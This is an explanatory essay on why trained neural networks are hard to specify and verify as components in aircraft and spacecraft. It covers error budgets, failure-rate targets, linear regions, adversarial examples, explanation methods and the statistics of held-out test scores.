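# Why deep neural networks are hard to characterise for systems engineers

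## What must a systems engineer know about a component, and what does a trained network offer?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers build such networks into aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles, mainly for perception (finding a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image), guidance (choosing a path) and control (commanding the actuators that keep the vehicle on that path). The systems engineer, whose job is to make the parts work together, has to characterise the network as a component. This means writing down what it does, within which bounds and under which conditions, and supporting that statement with evidence. Engineers have routine ways of doing this for a pressure sensor or a valve, but mostly lack them for a deep network. Many call the network a black box because they can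 observe its inputs and outputs but cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its internal structure.

### The numbers that other engineers depend on

For a sensor that measures the distance between two spacecraft, the requirement is what it must deliver, such as ten readings a second. The operating envelope is the range of temperatures, vibration levels, supply voltages and distances over which the requirement holds, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable error inside that envelope. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of use. The margin is the difference between what the sensor can do and what the system requires of it. The same terms describe an actuator, though the units differ.

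The envelope matters to whoever installs the sensor. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners, says that equipment in service should meet conditions no more severe than those for which it has passed qualification tests. Somebody therefore has to compare the test conditions with those the aircraft will meet: its normal flight envelope, turbulence, lightning and rain, and also the vibration, power variations and heat from neighbouring equipment inside the airframe. Engineers of automated vehicles write a similar list of the conditions in which a whole system has to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD for a car might be "motorways, daylight, no snow, below 100 km/h".

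Engineers combine component tolerances in an error budget, which they can't calculate if any of the tolerances is missing. Suppose the distance sensor, the control law and the thruster add independent errors to the spacecraft's final position, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 3, 4 and 12 cm. Hanson and Beard's *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification* combines such errors by taking the root of the sum of their squares, here √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 cm. It then multiplies this by the number of standard deviations that matches the wanted probability. For a value that 99.73% of cases stay below, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, that number is 2.782, which gives about 36 cm. If the docking port accepts 45 cm, the design has 9 cm of margin. The engineer can also see where to spend money, because halving the sensor's error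 reduces the 13 cm only to 12.7, while halving the thruster's reduces it to 7.8.

A control law, the rule that turns measured errors into actuator commands, has its own margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can grow, and the phase margin is the extra lag the loop can absorb, before the vehicle becomes unstable. Most traditional stability requirements rest on these two numbers, according to the Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), a paper by guidance, navigation and control (GNC) specialists from NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and their partners. The paper adds that the margins do not hold for multivariable, uncertain systems that adapt during operation, and that no standard metrics exist for writing requirements on such systems. A network with frozen weights does not adapt in flight, so this warning applies to it only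 partly. But the network is still nonlinear, so a gain margin calculated around one state of the vehicle may not hold at another.

### How rare a failure has to be

Failure rates go into a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If two independent sensors must both fail in the same hour, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, the tree gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for that hour. The FAA grades the acceptable result by its consequences:

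| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | on the order of 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | on the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ |

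One event in 10⁹ hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

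The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability, and it does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Designers can therefore rarely let an aircraft's safety depend on a network alone, however low its calculated failure probability.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes systems that run continuously, for which engineers state failures per unit of time, from systems that respond to separate demands, for which they state a probability of failure per demand. A perception network fits the per-demand measure, with each camera image as one demand. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 an hour. If any single wrong answer caused a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour would therefore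 allow a failure probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Real designs compare successive images and add backup channels, so the network itself can be allowed a much higher failure probability. It is hard to determine how much higher, because a difficult image may make the main and backup channels fail together. Zhao and colleagues list the division of a reliability target between such channels as an open problem.

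### A network small enough to count

In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) trained a network to steer one spacecraft (the chaser) to a rendezvous with another (the target). The network takes four inputs, the chaser's position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, v_y) relative to the target in the orbital plane, and outputs the two components of the thrust direction.

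The chaser moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear description of motion near a target on a circular orbit. Wang, Armellin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations*, use the same equations for a closely related problem. With n for the angular rate of the orbit and aₓ, a_y for the acceleration from the thruster, they amount to:

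- dvₓ/dt = 3n²x + 2n·v_y + aₓ
- dv_y/dt = −2n·vₓ + a_y

The terms in n make the chaser drift even with its engine off, so pointing straight at the target is generally not the fastest way to reach it. The thrust may also be tiny. The 30 kg spacecraft that Wang and colleagues simulate has a 2.5-millinewton thruster, so an hour of full thrust changes its speed by about 0.3 m/s. Finding the quickest route is an optimal control problem, which an onboard computer often can't solve fast enough. A trained network replaces the solver with a few thousand multiplications and additions.

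In Evans and Armellin's scenario, the nominal flight lasts 3.34 hours. They set the acceptable error on arrival at 5 m in position and 0.01 m/s in velocity, and combine the two into a single measure.

Between input and output the network has five hidden layers of 32 neurons each. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Evans and Armellin chose a sine for this curve. (Without some such curve the five layers would collapse into a single linear formula.) The output layer only does the weighted sum. The adjustable numbers are easy to count:

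- first hidden layer: 4 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 160
- four further hidden layers: 4 × (32 × 32 weights + 32 biases) = 4,224
- output layer: 32 × 2 weights + 2 biases = 66

The network has 4,450 weights and biases in total. Networks that interpret camera images often have millions, so this is an easy case. Evans and Armellin wanted a satisfactory controller on which to demonstrate a method of analysis, not the best possible one.

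### How training sets the weights

Training needs examples with known answers. Evans and Armellin took theirs from a polynomial map, a formula from their earlier work that quickly gives the time-optimal trajectory from a displaced starting point. They divided each training trajectory into 100 equal time intervals, drew one state at random from each, and paired it with the optimal thrust direction there. The 10 million samples in their training set therefore come from about 100,000 trajectories. Samples from the same trajectory are related, so the set contains less information than 10 million independent samples would.

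The weights start as random numbers, and the computer adjusts them without a person choosing the value of any particular weight. At each step it runs 1,000 samples through the network, compares the output directions with the optimal ones, and averages the squared differences to get the loss. The computer then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each of the 4,450 weights would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. One pass through the training set takes 10,000 steps, and Evans and Armellin ran 300 passes, about three million steps in all.

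A low loss on the training samples could mean only that the network reproduces those samples well, so engineers keep some labelled examples out of the fitting, normally in two sets. The validation set guides choices during development. Evans and Armellin used one of 100,000 samples to decide when to shrink the training steps, which they did whenever the validation loss had failed to improve by 1% over ten passes. Because the validation set influences the design, it can't give an unbiased measure of the result, so engineers reserve a separate test set for the final measurement. Evans and Armellin's test set has 1,000 samples, one from each of 1,000 trajectories.

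*Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) describes a typical split as 70% of the data for training and 30% for validation. Evans and Armellin could generate as much data as they wanted and managed with a validation set one hundredth the size of the training set. Santhanam and colleagues also ask that the final test data have the same distribution as the mission conditions. That is easy to arrange when a formula produces the data, but much harder when the data are photographs of roads.

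### From single commands to whole flights

A test score for the rendezvous network measures how accurately it predicts single thrust directions, but the requirement is about where the chaser is after more than three hours. Each command changes the state on which the next command depends, so small errors may cancel, or they may push the chaser into states where the network is worse. To find out, engineers run a Monte Carlo campaign with the network in a simulation of the whole flight.

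Engineers list the uncertain quantities, such as the starting position, the thruster's strength and the sensor's error, and assign each a dispersion, the range or distribution its values are drawn from. The computer draws one value for each quantity, simulates the flight and records the result. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with new values, and the engineers count how many flights met the requirement.

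Hanson and Beard describe how NASA uses the count to decide whether a design passes. Under a typical verification statement, a launch vehicle must meet some requirement in at least a given percentage of cases, with 10% "consumer risk", which is the chance that the campaign passes a design that falls short. The statement includes consumer risk because the count would vary somewhat between campaigns with different random numbers. Without it, an engineer could run a handful of cases, get lucky, and declare success. Hanson and Beard's examples use campaigns of about 2,000 simulated flights.

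The result depends on the dispersions and on which quantities are varied at random. Hanson and Beard separate out what engineers will know before a particular rocket flies, such as the performance of an engine that has already fired on a test stand. They build one model of a heavy, slow rocket and another of a light, fast one, and run a campaign for each. A single campaign that varied everything would give the success rate of a hypothetical fleet, and a heavy, slow rocket from that fleet might succeed much less often.

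### What the engineer receives

Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to test trained networks in astrodynamics, according to ESA's project page *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024). So for a network like this one, an engineer who asked for the entries on the distance sensor's data sheet would usually get a file of 4,450 numbers, an average error on the test set and a table of simulated arrivals. Evans and Armellin, who later published the kind of analysis covered on the ESA page, went further and calculated limits on the outcome for whole regions of starting positions. The usual package falls short of the engineer's request in three ways.

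Santhanam and colleagues write that each unit of conventional software has an expected behaviour known at design time, and a defect is a departure from it. In deep learning, they argue, the training data replace the specification. That seems right for a pedestrian detector, since nobody can write an equation that defines a pedestrian. It is too strong for the rendezvous controller, because an optimal direction exists for every state in the problem, and anyone who can solve for it can check the network's answer. Still, no engineer can point to a group of weights and name the part of the requirement it fulfils, or tell by inspecting the weights where the controller will do badly.

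**A trained network comes with an average score instead of a bound.** A performance bound is a limit that a component's error will not exceed, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. A mean error provides no such limit. Suppose the thrust direction is off by 0.1° in 999 of 1,000 test states and points exactly backwards in the other. The mean error is 0.28°, which looks excellent despite the reversed thrust. Wang and colleagues count the missing guarantee of stability among the main drawbacks of learned guidance. Ordinary training on examples does not provide one, so they train the network together with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must decrease as the spacecraft approaches its target.

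A Monte Carlo campaign tests a finite set of points. If the dispersions are right, it can support a requirement of the form "in at least 99% of cases", but not a claim about every case. Evans and Armellin's conclusion that the method is unsuitable for safety verification is therefore too broad. Engineers also test conventional components at a finite number of points, and may test a sensor at only a few temperatures. They accept the gaps because the sensor's physics gives them reason to expect gradual change between those temperatures. They need some other reason to expect this of a network. Researchers have found adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to make a network's output wrong. The sine curves in the rendezvous controller make its output a smooth function of the state, but a smooth function can still change a lot between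 neighbouring test points.

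## Why can the behaviour of a network not be read from its weights?

People call a network a black box for several reasons, and publishing the weights removes only one of them. A supplier may keep the weights secret, as it may the source code of an engine controller. But an engineer who has every weight may still be unable to work out from them what the network will do. The engineer may also find that no part of the network exists to meet a particular requirement, so there are no requirements to check the individual parts against.

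Jenna Burrell drew a similar distinction in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. She attributes opacity to secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and machine learning itself. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a discussion of AI in medicine, quotes her description of the third kind as a mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human-scale reasoning. Burrell does not list missing requirements, which matter more to an aircraft builder than to someone running a spam filter.

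Evans and Armellin's rendezvous controller has 4,450 weights and biases. A reader could use them to compute, with a calculator, the thrust direction for any one state. To predict the direction for other states without computing it, the reader would have to understand the numbers, which are hard to interpret. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of numbers but leaves every output the same. Each layer of 32 neurons has 32! possible orders, so the five hidden layers give about 10¹⁷⁷ different lists for the same controller.

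Retraining adds to the difficulty, because two training runs that start from different random weights generally end with different weights. A reviewer who has worked out what one neuron does will probably have to start again after retraining. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the trained function from the opacity of the training process, and connects the latter with sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

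### One formula for each piece

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the most common activation functions. It passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, and all its layers reduce to one linear formula.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons. The first layer computes x, y and −y. At x = 1 and y = 3, the third value is negative, so the layer passes on 1, 3 and 0. The next layer turns these into 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. If x rises to 1.1, the same neurons stay on and the output becomes −1.1. The output is −x wherever x is positive and y is larger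 than x. If x rises to 4, one neuron in the second layer switches off, and the formula for the output changes to −y.

An activation pattern is a combination of on and off neurons that some input produces. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the network follows a single linear formula throughout it. Six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, but only seven occur in this network, and they produce only three different formulas. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, which give counts between three and seven for this small network.

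Control engineers have long used this kind of structure. In gain scheduling, they design separate linear control laws for different speeds and altitudes, and the flight computer switches between them. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) point out the similarity in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But an engineer chose each law in a gain schedule and can calculate its margins, whereas training produced the formulas in the network.

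### How many pieces there are

If the rendezvous controller used ReLUs instead of sine curves, its 160 hidden neurons would have 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations of on and off. Most of these could never occur, so the number greatly exaggerates the difficulty of understanding the network. Each neuron in the first layer would switch on or off at one flat boundary in the four-dimensional input space, and 32 such boundaries can cut the space into at most 41,449 pieces. Each later layer could cut each existing piece into at most 41,449 smaller ones. With five layers, there could be at most 41,449⁵ pieces, or about 10²³, and each piece has only one combination.

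The usual number is far lower still. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate the average at no more than about

(number of neurons)^(number of inputs) ÷ (number of inputs)!

For the rendezvous controller, this estimate is 160⁴ ÷ 24, or about 27 million pieces, regardless of the network's depth. A network could have many more pieces only if its neurons switched on and off repeatedly as the input moved along a line. That requires very steep or very well coordinated slopes, which training rarely produces.

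Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives a limit of this form for random weights, with a constant that depends on the slopes and biases, but it doesn't guarantee that this constant stays small during training. They therefore counted the pieces as a network trained. A network with two inputs and 96 neurons should have about 96² ÷ 2 = 4,608 pieces. They trained one to memorise random labels for random points, a task where having many pieces helps, and the count never rose above a small multiple of that figure. The limit seems to come from ordinary training, because *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a special pretraining method that forces the number of pieces to grow exponentially.

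Exact counts exist for some engineering networks. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) describes a program that starts in one piece, finds its sides, and steps across each side into the next piece until it has listed them all. It found 248 pieces in a 40-neuron network that predicts the next state of an oscillator from two inputs. Applying the same network ten times in a row, to predict ten steps ahead, gave 33,946 pieces. A larger example combines a camera-based steering controller for a taxiing aircraft with learned models of the camera image and the aircraft's motion. The program took 44 hours to list its 93,298 pieces, which cover positions within 5 m of the centreline and headings within 15° of it.

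Twenty-seven million pieces are still too many to review by hand. Each has eight gains and two constants, and a reviewer who spent one second on each piece would need 316 days without a break. However, a computer could search the list, for example to find the piece with the steepest response. So although the weights of a small controller are hard to read, an engineer can convert them into a more usable form.

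This reassuring estimate doesn't carry over to a network that takes thousands of pixels from a camera, because Hanin and Rolnick's limit goes back to 2 to the power of the number of neurons when a network has more inputs than neurons. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can count the pieces of every network in a reasonable time, even when the networks have only one hidden layer. That is a worst-case result, and the counts above show that particular small networks are manageable.

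The number of pieces is also a poor indicator of whether the network behaves correctly. Cohan and colleagues trained controllers for simulated walking and swimming robots and counted the boundaries that the final controller's path crossed. For their main example, the count rose by only about 50% between the random starting weights, which moved the robot uselessly, and the trained controller, which made it run.

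### What goes missing from the review

Aviation engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. If a spacecraft must switch off its thruster within 5 m of the target, a programmer can write that as one condition in the code, which a reviewer can read and a tester can check. If the limit later becomes 4 m, the programmer changes one number and the team knows what to retest. Tracing code back to requirements also exposes functions that nobody asked for.

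SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, contrasts conventional software with a learned design. Humans write conventional software so that other humans can explain and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the machine's low-level design or trace it directly to functional needs. If the requirement changes, the developer trains the network again, perhaps with new data, and any of its weights may change. The commands may then differ even in states far from the target, which the new requirement did not concern.

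For the same reason, engineers cannot review a network by inspecting its weights. A programmer reading someone else's code can spot a missing minus sign or a possible division by zero, but a weight that will cause errors looks like any other number in the file.

The engineer also loses the usual reason for trusting a system's outputs between test points. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains that systems described by continuous functions hold "no hidden surprises", because small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output. If the parts stay within their normal operating range, engineers can trust such a system after combining mathematical analysis with a modest amount of testing.

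Interpolation can be unsafe for a ReLU network even though the network is a continuous function. Parnas's description, which implies otherwise, is a little loose, because continuity does not limit how steep a function can be. Physics does not limit the steepness of a trained network either. A classifier reports the label with the highest score, so its output can also jump from "runway" to "road" while the scores change continuously.

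### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* how badly interpolation can fail. They slightly altered photographs that image classifiers had labelled correctly, so that the classifiers mislabelled them. Separately trained networks often mislabelled these adversarial examples too.

The linear pieces are part of the explanation. A network might take 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and near some image its formula might multiply each pixel by either +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by 0.01. An engineer who tested this network with random noise would underestimate its worst response by a factor of a hundred.

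With n equally weighted inputs the factor is √n, which is only 2 for the four inputs of the rendezvous controller. Adversarial images, which Evans and Armellin cite as a reason to distrust Monte Carlo tests of controllers, are therefore weaker evidence about controllers than about camera networks. Having few inputs does not remove the problem. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports on a digit reader and on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with five inputs each. It describes adversarial examples that domain experts confirmed, and proves 125 regions of the ACAS Xu input space free of any misclassification. Interpolation was therefore justified in some places and failed in others.

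The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data. It helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Performance Analyses* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. In February 2026, Evans and Armellin still called the vulnerability a major concern for safety-critical uses.

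Adversarial examples show that a correct answer on one image does not guarantee correct answers on similar images. They do not measure how often a network will fail in use, because few runway images are altered by an attacker, and ordinary haze or dirt is unlikely to produce the worst combination of pixel changes by chance. To draw conclusions about the images between those tested, an engineer needs a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input, known as the Lipschitz constant. With this limit, a grid of tests can also provide information about the points between them.

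### What explanation methods supply

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a network's outputs. A method is useful in a specification only if it describes the network faithfully and produces a number that holds over a stated range of conditions.

A saliency map, or heatmap, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced one output. The simplest kind uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. In a ReLU network these slopes are the coefficients of the current linear piece, so they are exact but hold only inside that piece. In Stargalla and colleagues' example, the output at x = 1 and y = 3 is −x, and the map would show that y has no influence. If y drops to 0.9, the output becomes −y and only y matters. A data sheet would need the steepest slope over the whole operating range, which a map of one input can't provide.

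Some maps do not accurately reflect the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, which ought to change the map completely. Maps of plain slopes did change, but those from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. Those methods were apparently picking out edges in the image regardless of what the network had learned. Evans and Armellin raise a different objection to using maps for guidance, which is that a map explains a single command, whereas the outcome depends on many commands in succession.

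Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Applied to a network, they divide the difference between its output and some reference output among its inputs. The computer replaces the reference values with the actual ones, one input at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. For example, an alarm might sound only when both a radar and a camera detect an obstacle. If neither sensor detects one in the reference case, each gets half the credit. If the radar already detects one in the reference case, the camera gets all of it. Both calculations are correct, so a Shapley value means little unless the analyst also states the reference.

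Shapley values are hard to use as a budget because they apply to one set of input values and set no limit for any other, even though they always add up to the full difference between the network's output and a baseline. Software also has to estimate them, because the number of combinations doubles with every added input, from 16 for four inputs to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000 pixels. Even exact values can mislead. *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents simple logical functions for which an input that appears in no minimal explanation of the decision gets a larger value than one that does. An engineer might still use Shapley values to decide which inputs to vary in a test.

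Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and tries to find the procedure that the weights carry out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) approximated part of an Anthropic language model with more interpretable units. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. Replacing it with the representation of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is a better test of faithfulness than most saliency maps get, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention before making it. But they report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

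This work yields a description of a mechanism, which a reviewer could use but which has no tolerance attached. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proving a minimum accuracy for a small network that picks the largest of a few numbers. The proof relies on an understanding of how the network works, and it takes less computation than checking every input. A specification could include a minimum accuracy like this. So far the method has worked on a toy problem, which is much simpler than detecting pedestrians.

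### Conventional software is hard to understand too

Parnas was writing about ordinary software, not neural networks, after resigning from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme. No continuous function describes the behaviour of such software. He argued that even in a well-structured program, the human mind cannot fully comprehend the conditions that arise when many components interact. If engineers accept such software in aircraft, they need a reason to treat neural networks differently.

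According to a commentary on network testing in Communications of the ACM, most complex software is about as impossible to reason about in full as a neural network, but engineers have methods for reasoning formally about software's critical components and testing them extensively. It says they have almost no equivalent methods for networks. That claim is outdated, since both the RPM program and Evans and Armellin's calculation apply formal reasoning to small networks. A better distinction comes from Parnas's advice to build software from small programs that an engineer can analyse completely, one at a time. Interactions between these programs may still cause surprises, but the engineer understands each program, whereas a trained network usually has no parts that can be analysed this way.

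Another reply is that engineers can specify a component by its inputs and outputs without examining its internals, as they do with a sensor they buy from a supplier. This works well for the rendezvous controller, where the opacity of the weights causes engineers fairly little difficulty. Evans and Armellin bound where the spacecraft can end up without interpreting any weights, and they note that their method would suit any smooth controller in a smooth system.

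But specifying a network by its inputs and outputs requires a definition of the right output, and for a pedestrian detector only the labelled images provide one. Zhao and colleagues call a dataset at best an incomplete description of the problem. An engineer can neither read the detector's behaviour from its weights nor write down the full requirement, and so has to judge it by its performance on labelled images it has not seen before.

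## What does a score on held-out data establish?

Suppose a runway detector mislabels 100 of the 10,000 images in its test set, and assume for now that operational images come from the same distribution. The 1% then estimates the detector's mean error, the share of all operational images it would get wrong. A different 10,000 images would give a somewhat different count, so the engineer also needs an upper limit on the mean error.

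### From an error count to an upper limit

If the test images are independent, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The chance of seeing 100 or fewer errors is about 18% if the true error rate is 1.1%, and less than 4% if it is 1.2%. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the error rate at which the chance of 100 or fewer errors is 5%, here 1.18%, and takes it as the upper limit with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, in that engineers who applied it to many networks would set the limit below the true error rate at most one time in twenty.

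Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder limit that needs only a pocket calculator. For n independent samples whose errors all lie between 0 and 1, it states that

P(true mean − measured mean ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to a risk δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n). With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the limit is 2.2%. This limit is looser because it has to cover the most variable case, an error rate near 50%, where the standard deviation of the error count is five times as large as at 1%. The margin generally shrinks with the square root of the test set's size (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025, *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*), and faster when the test error is almost zero. Halving it normally takes four times as many images.

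Both calculations assume a random sample, which image collections rarely are. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that collectors usually fill a quota of images for each class from whatever search engine or camera is available. Confidence limits for random samples do not apply to quota samples, and Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation. That conclusion is too strong for engineers who control how the images are collected. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample of that hospital's images, if the images change little from year to year. An airline that recorded every approach to one airport could treat its recordings in much the same way.

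### Using the same test set again

Developers rarely test only one network. If they test k networks and keep the best, luck has probably made its score slightly too high. They can allow for this by dividing the risk δ equally among the networks, so that each gets δ/k and the margin becomes √(ln(k/δ) ÷ 2n). For 1,000 networks and 10,000 images, the margin grows only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

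Testing 1,000 networks on the same test set weakens its guarantee only modestly, provided the developers fix all the networks before they see any scores. Suppose the test labels are coin flips, so that no classifier can be right more than half the time on new images. A developer submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. After seeing the scores, the developer reverses the answers of those that scored below 50% and lets all of them vote. Each one now matches about 50.4% of the test labels, but the vote matches about 60%, even though it is still right only half the time on new images. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a test set's guarantee can disappear once developers have consulted the set as many times as it has examples.

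In practice the damage is usually much smaller. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions on the Kaggle platform found little overfitting to reused test sets, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence of it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests one explanation, which is that networks built for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives a developer far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a good score by luck.

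Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used 36,000 trained models to measure how much selecting on the test set inflates scores. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings, then picked one model by its validation score and another by its test score. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two methods did equally well in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model. On the image tasks, the average inflation was about half the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning on validation data can also mislead. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harm in about 60% of tuning runs, but substantial harm for flexible models tuned on a single validation set.

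Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to be free to tune on test data as long as they admit it. That seems reasonable for ranking models, since the rankings barely changed. It is a bad idea for a safety claim, because the resulting bias always makes the network look better and the confidence limit no longer holds. A developer who can't collect fresh data could use the method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), where a program controls access to the test set and limits what each answer reveals about it.

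### Ten thousand frames from fifty flights

Images from one flight share the weather, the camera and often the runway. If the detector gets one of them wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too. Let m be the number of images per flight and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two of them. Survey statisticians then use

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The divisor, called the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the mean. The variance increases because each image is correlated with the m − 1 others from its flight.

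If the 10,000 images come from 50 flights, m is 200. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, and the images are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. Treating the result as 5 errors in 480 raises the Clopper–Pearson limit from 1.2% to about 2.2%. This limit is approximate, and the engineer also has to estimate ρ from the data. More images from the same flights would hardly help, because at this ρ, 50 flights can provide the equivalent of at most 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 independent images. Taking the same total of 10,000 images from 100 flights, with 100 images from each, would nearly double the effective sample to about 920.

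Correlation does more harm when it connects the test set with the training set. If a developer shuffles all the frames and sets 20% aside for testing, practically every flight will have frames in both sets. The network can then do well by recognising a particular runway on a particular afternoon. This is called leakage, and the resulting score measures performance on new frames from flights that are also in the training set. Developers can prevent this by assigning each whole flight to one set. They can also cause leakage by keeping near-duplicate images in both sets or by using the test data when choosing the input scaling. No formula for the margin corrects for leakage, because the score itself is wrong.

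### Where the errors fall

Even a perfectly measured mean score does not show where the errors occur. The detector could score 99% by failing on 1% of images in every kind of weather, or by failing on every image with a low sun over a wet runway and no others, if those images make up 1% of the total.

A mean error rate limits the error rate in any one condition, but the limit is looser for rarer conditions. If the mean is at most 1.2% and low sun accounts for 10% of the images seen in operation, the error rate in low sun can be at most 12%. A condition that accounts for less than 1.2% of the images could have an error rate of 100%.

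Engineers can score such conditions separately, but each score is less precise because it uses fewer images. One error in 100 low-sun images is also 1%, but its upper limit is 4.7%. If they check 20 conditions and want 95% confidence in all the limits together, each limit can have only a 0.25% risk of being wrong instead of 5%, and the limit for low sun rises to about 8%. Separate scores also help only with conditions that somebody thought to label.

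For a network that outputs a quantity, such as the distance to the runway, the size of each error also matters, because the mean error can be small even if a rare error is huge, like the reversed thrust command. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because its margin is proportional to the largest possible error. If the mean error is 0.5 m but single errors can reach 500 m, the margin for 10,000 images is 500 × 0.0122, or about 6 m, which is twelve times the mean.

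A test set can supply a performance bound with a stated probability if the engineer counts errors instead of averaging them. The engineer picks a tolerance before the test, say 2 m, counts the images whose error exceeds it, and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to that count. Alternatively, the engineer can sort the 10,000 errors and take the 84th largest. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of future errors will be no larger than that one.

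### From one frame to a whole approach

A one-minute approach at ten images a second contains 600 images. If the detector errs independently on 1% of them, the average approach has six wrong images, and only about one in 400 has none. A filter that takes the majority of five successive images would then be wrong only about once in 100,000 times. If instead the errors all come from low sun, 99% of approaches have no errors, the rest are wrong from start to finish, and the filter doesn't help. An engineer therefore can't calculate the value of a filter from the single-image score alone.

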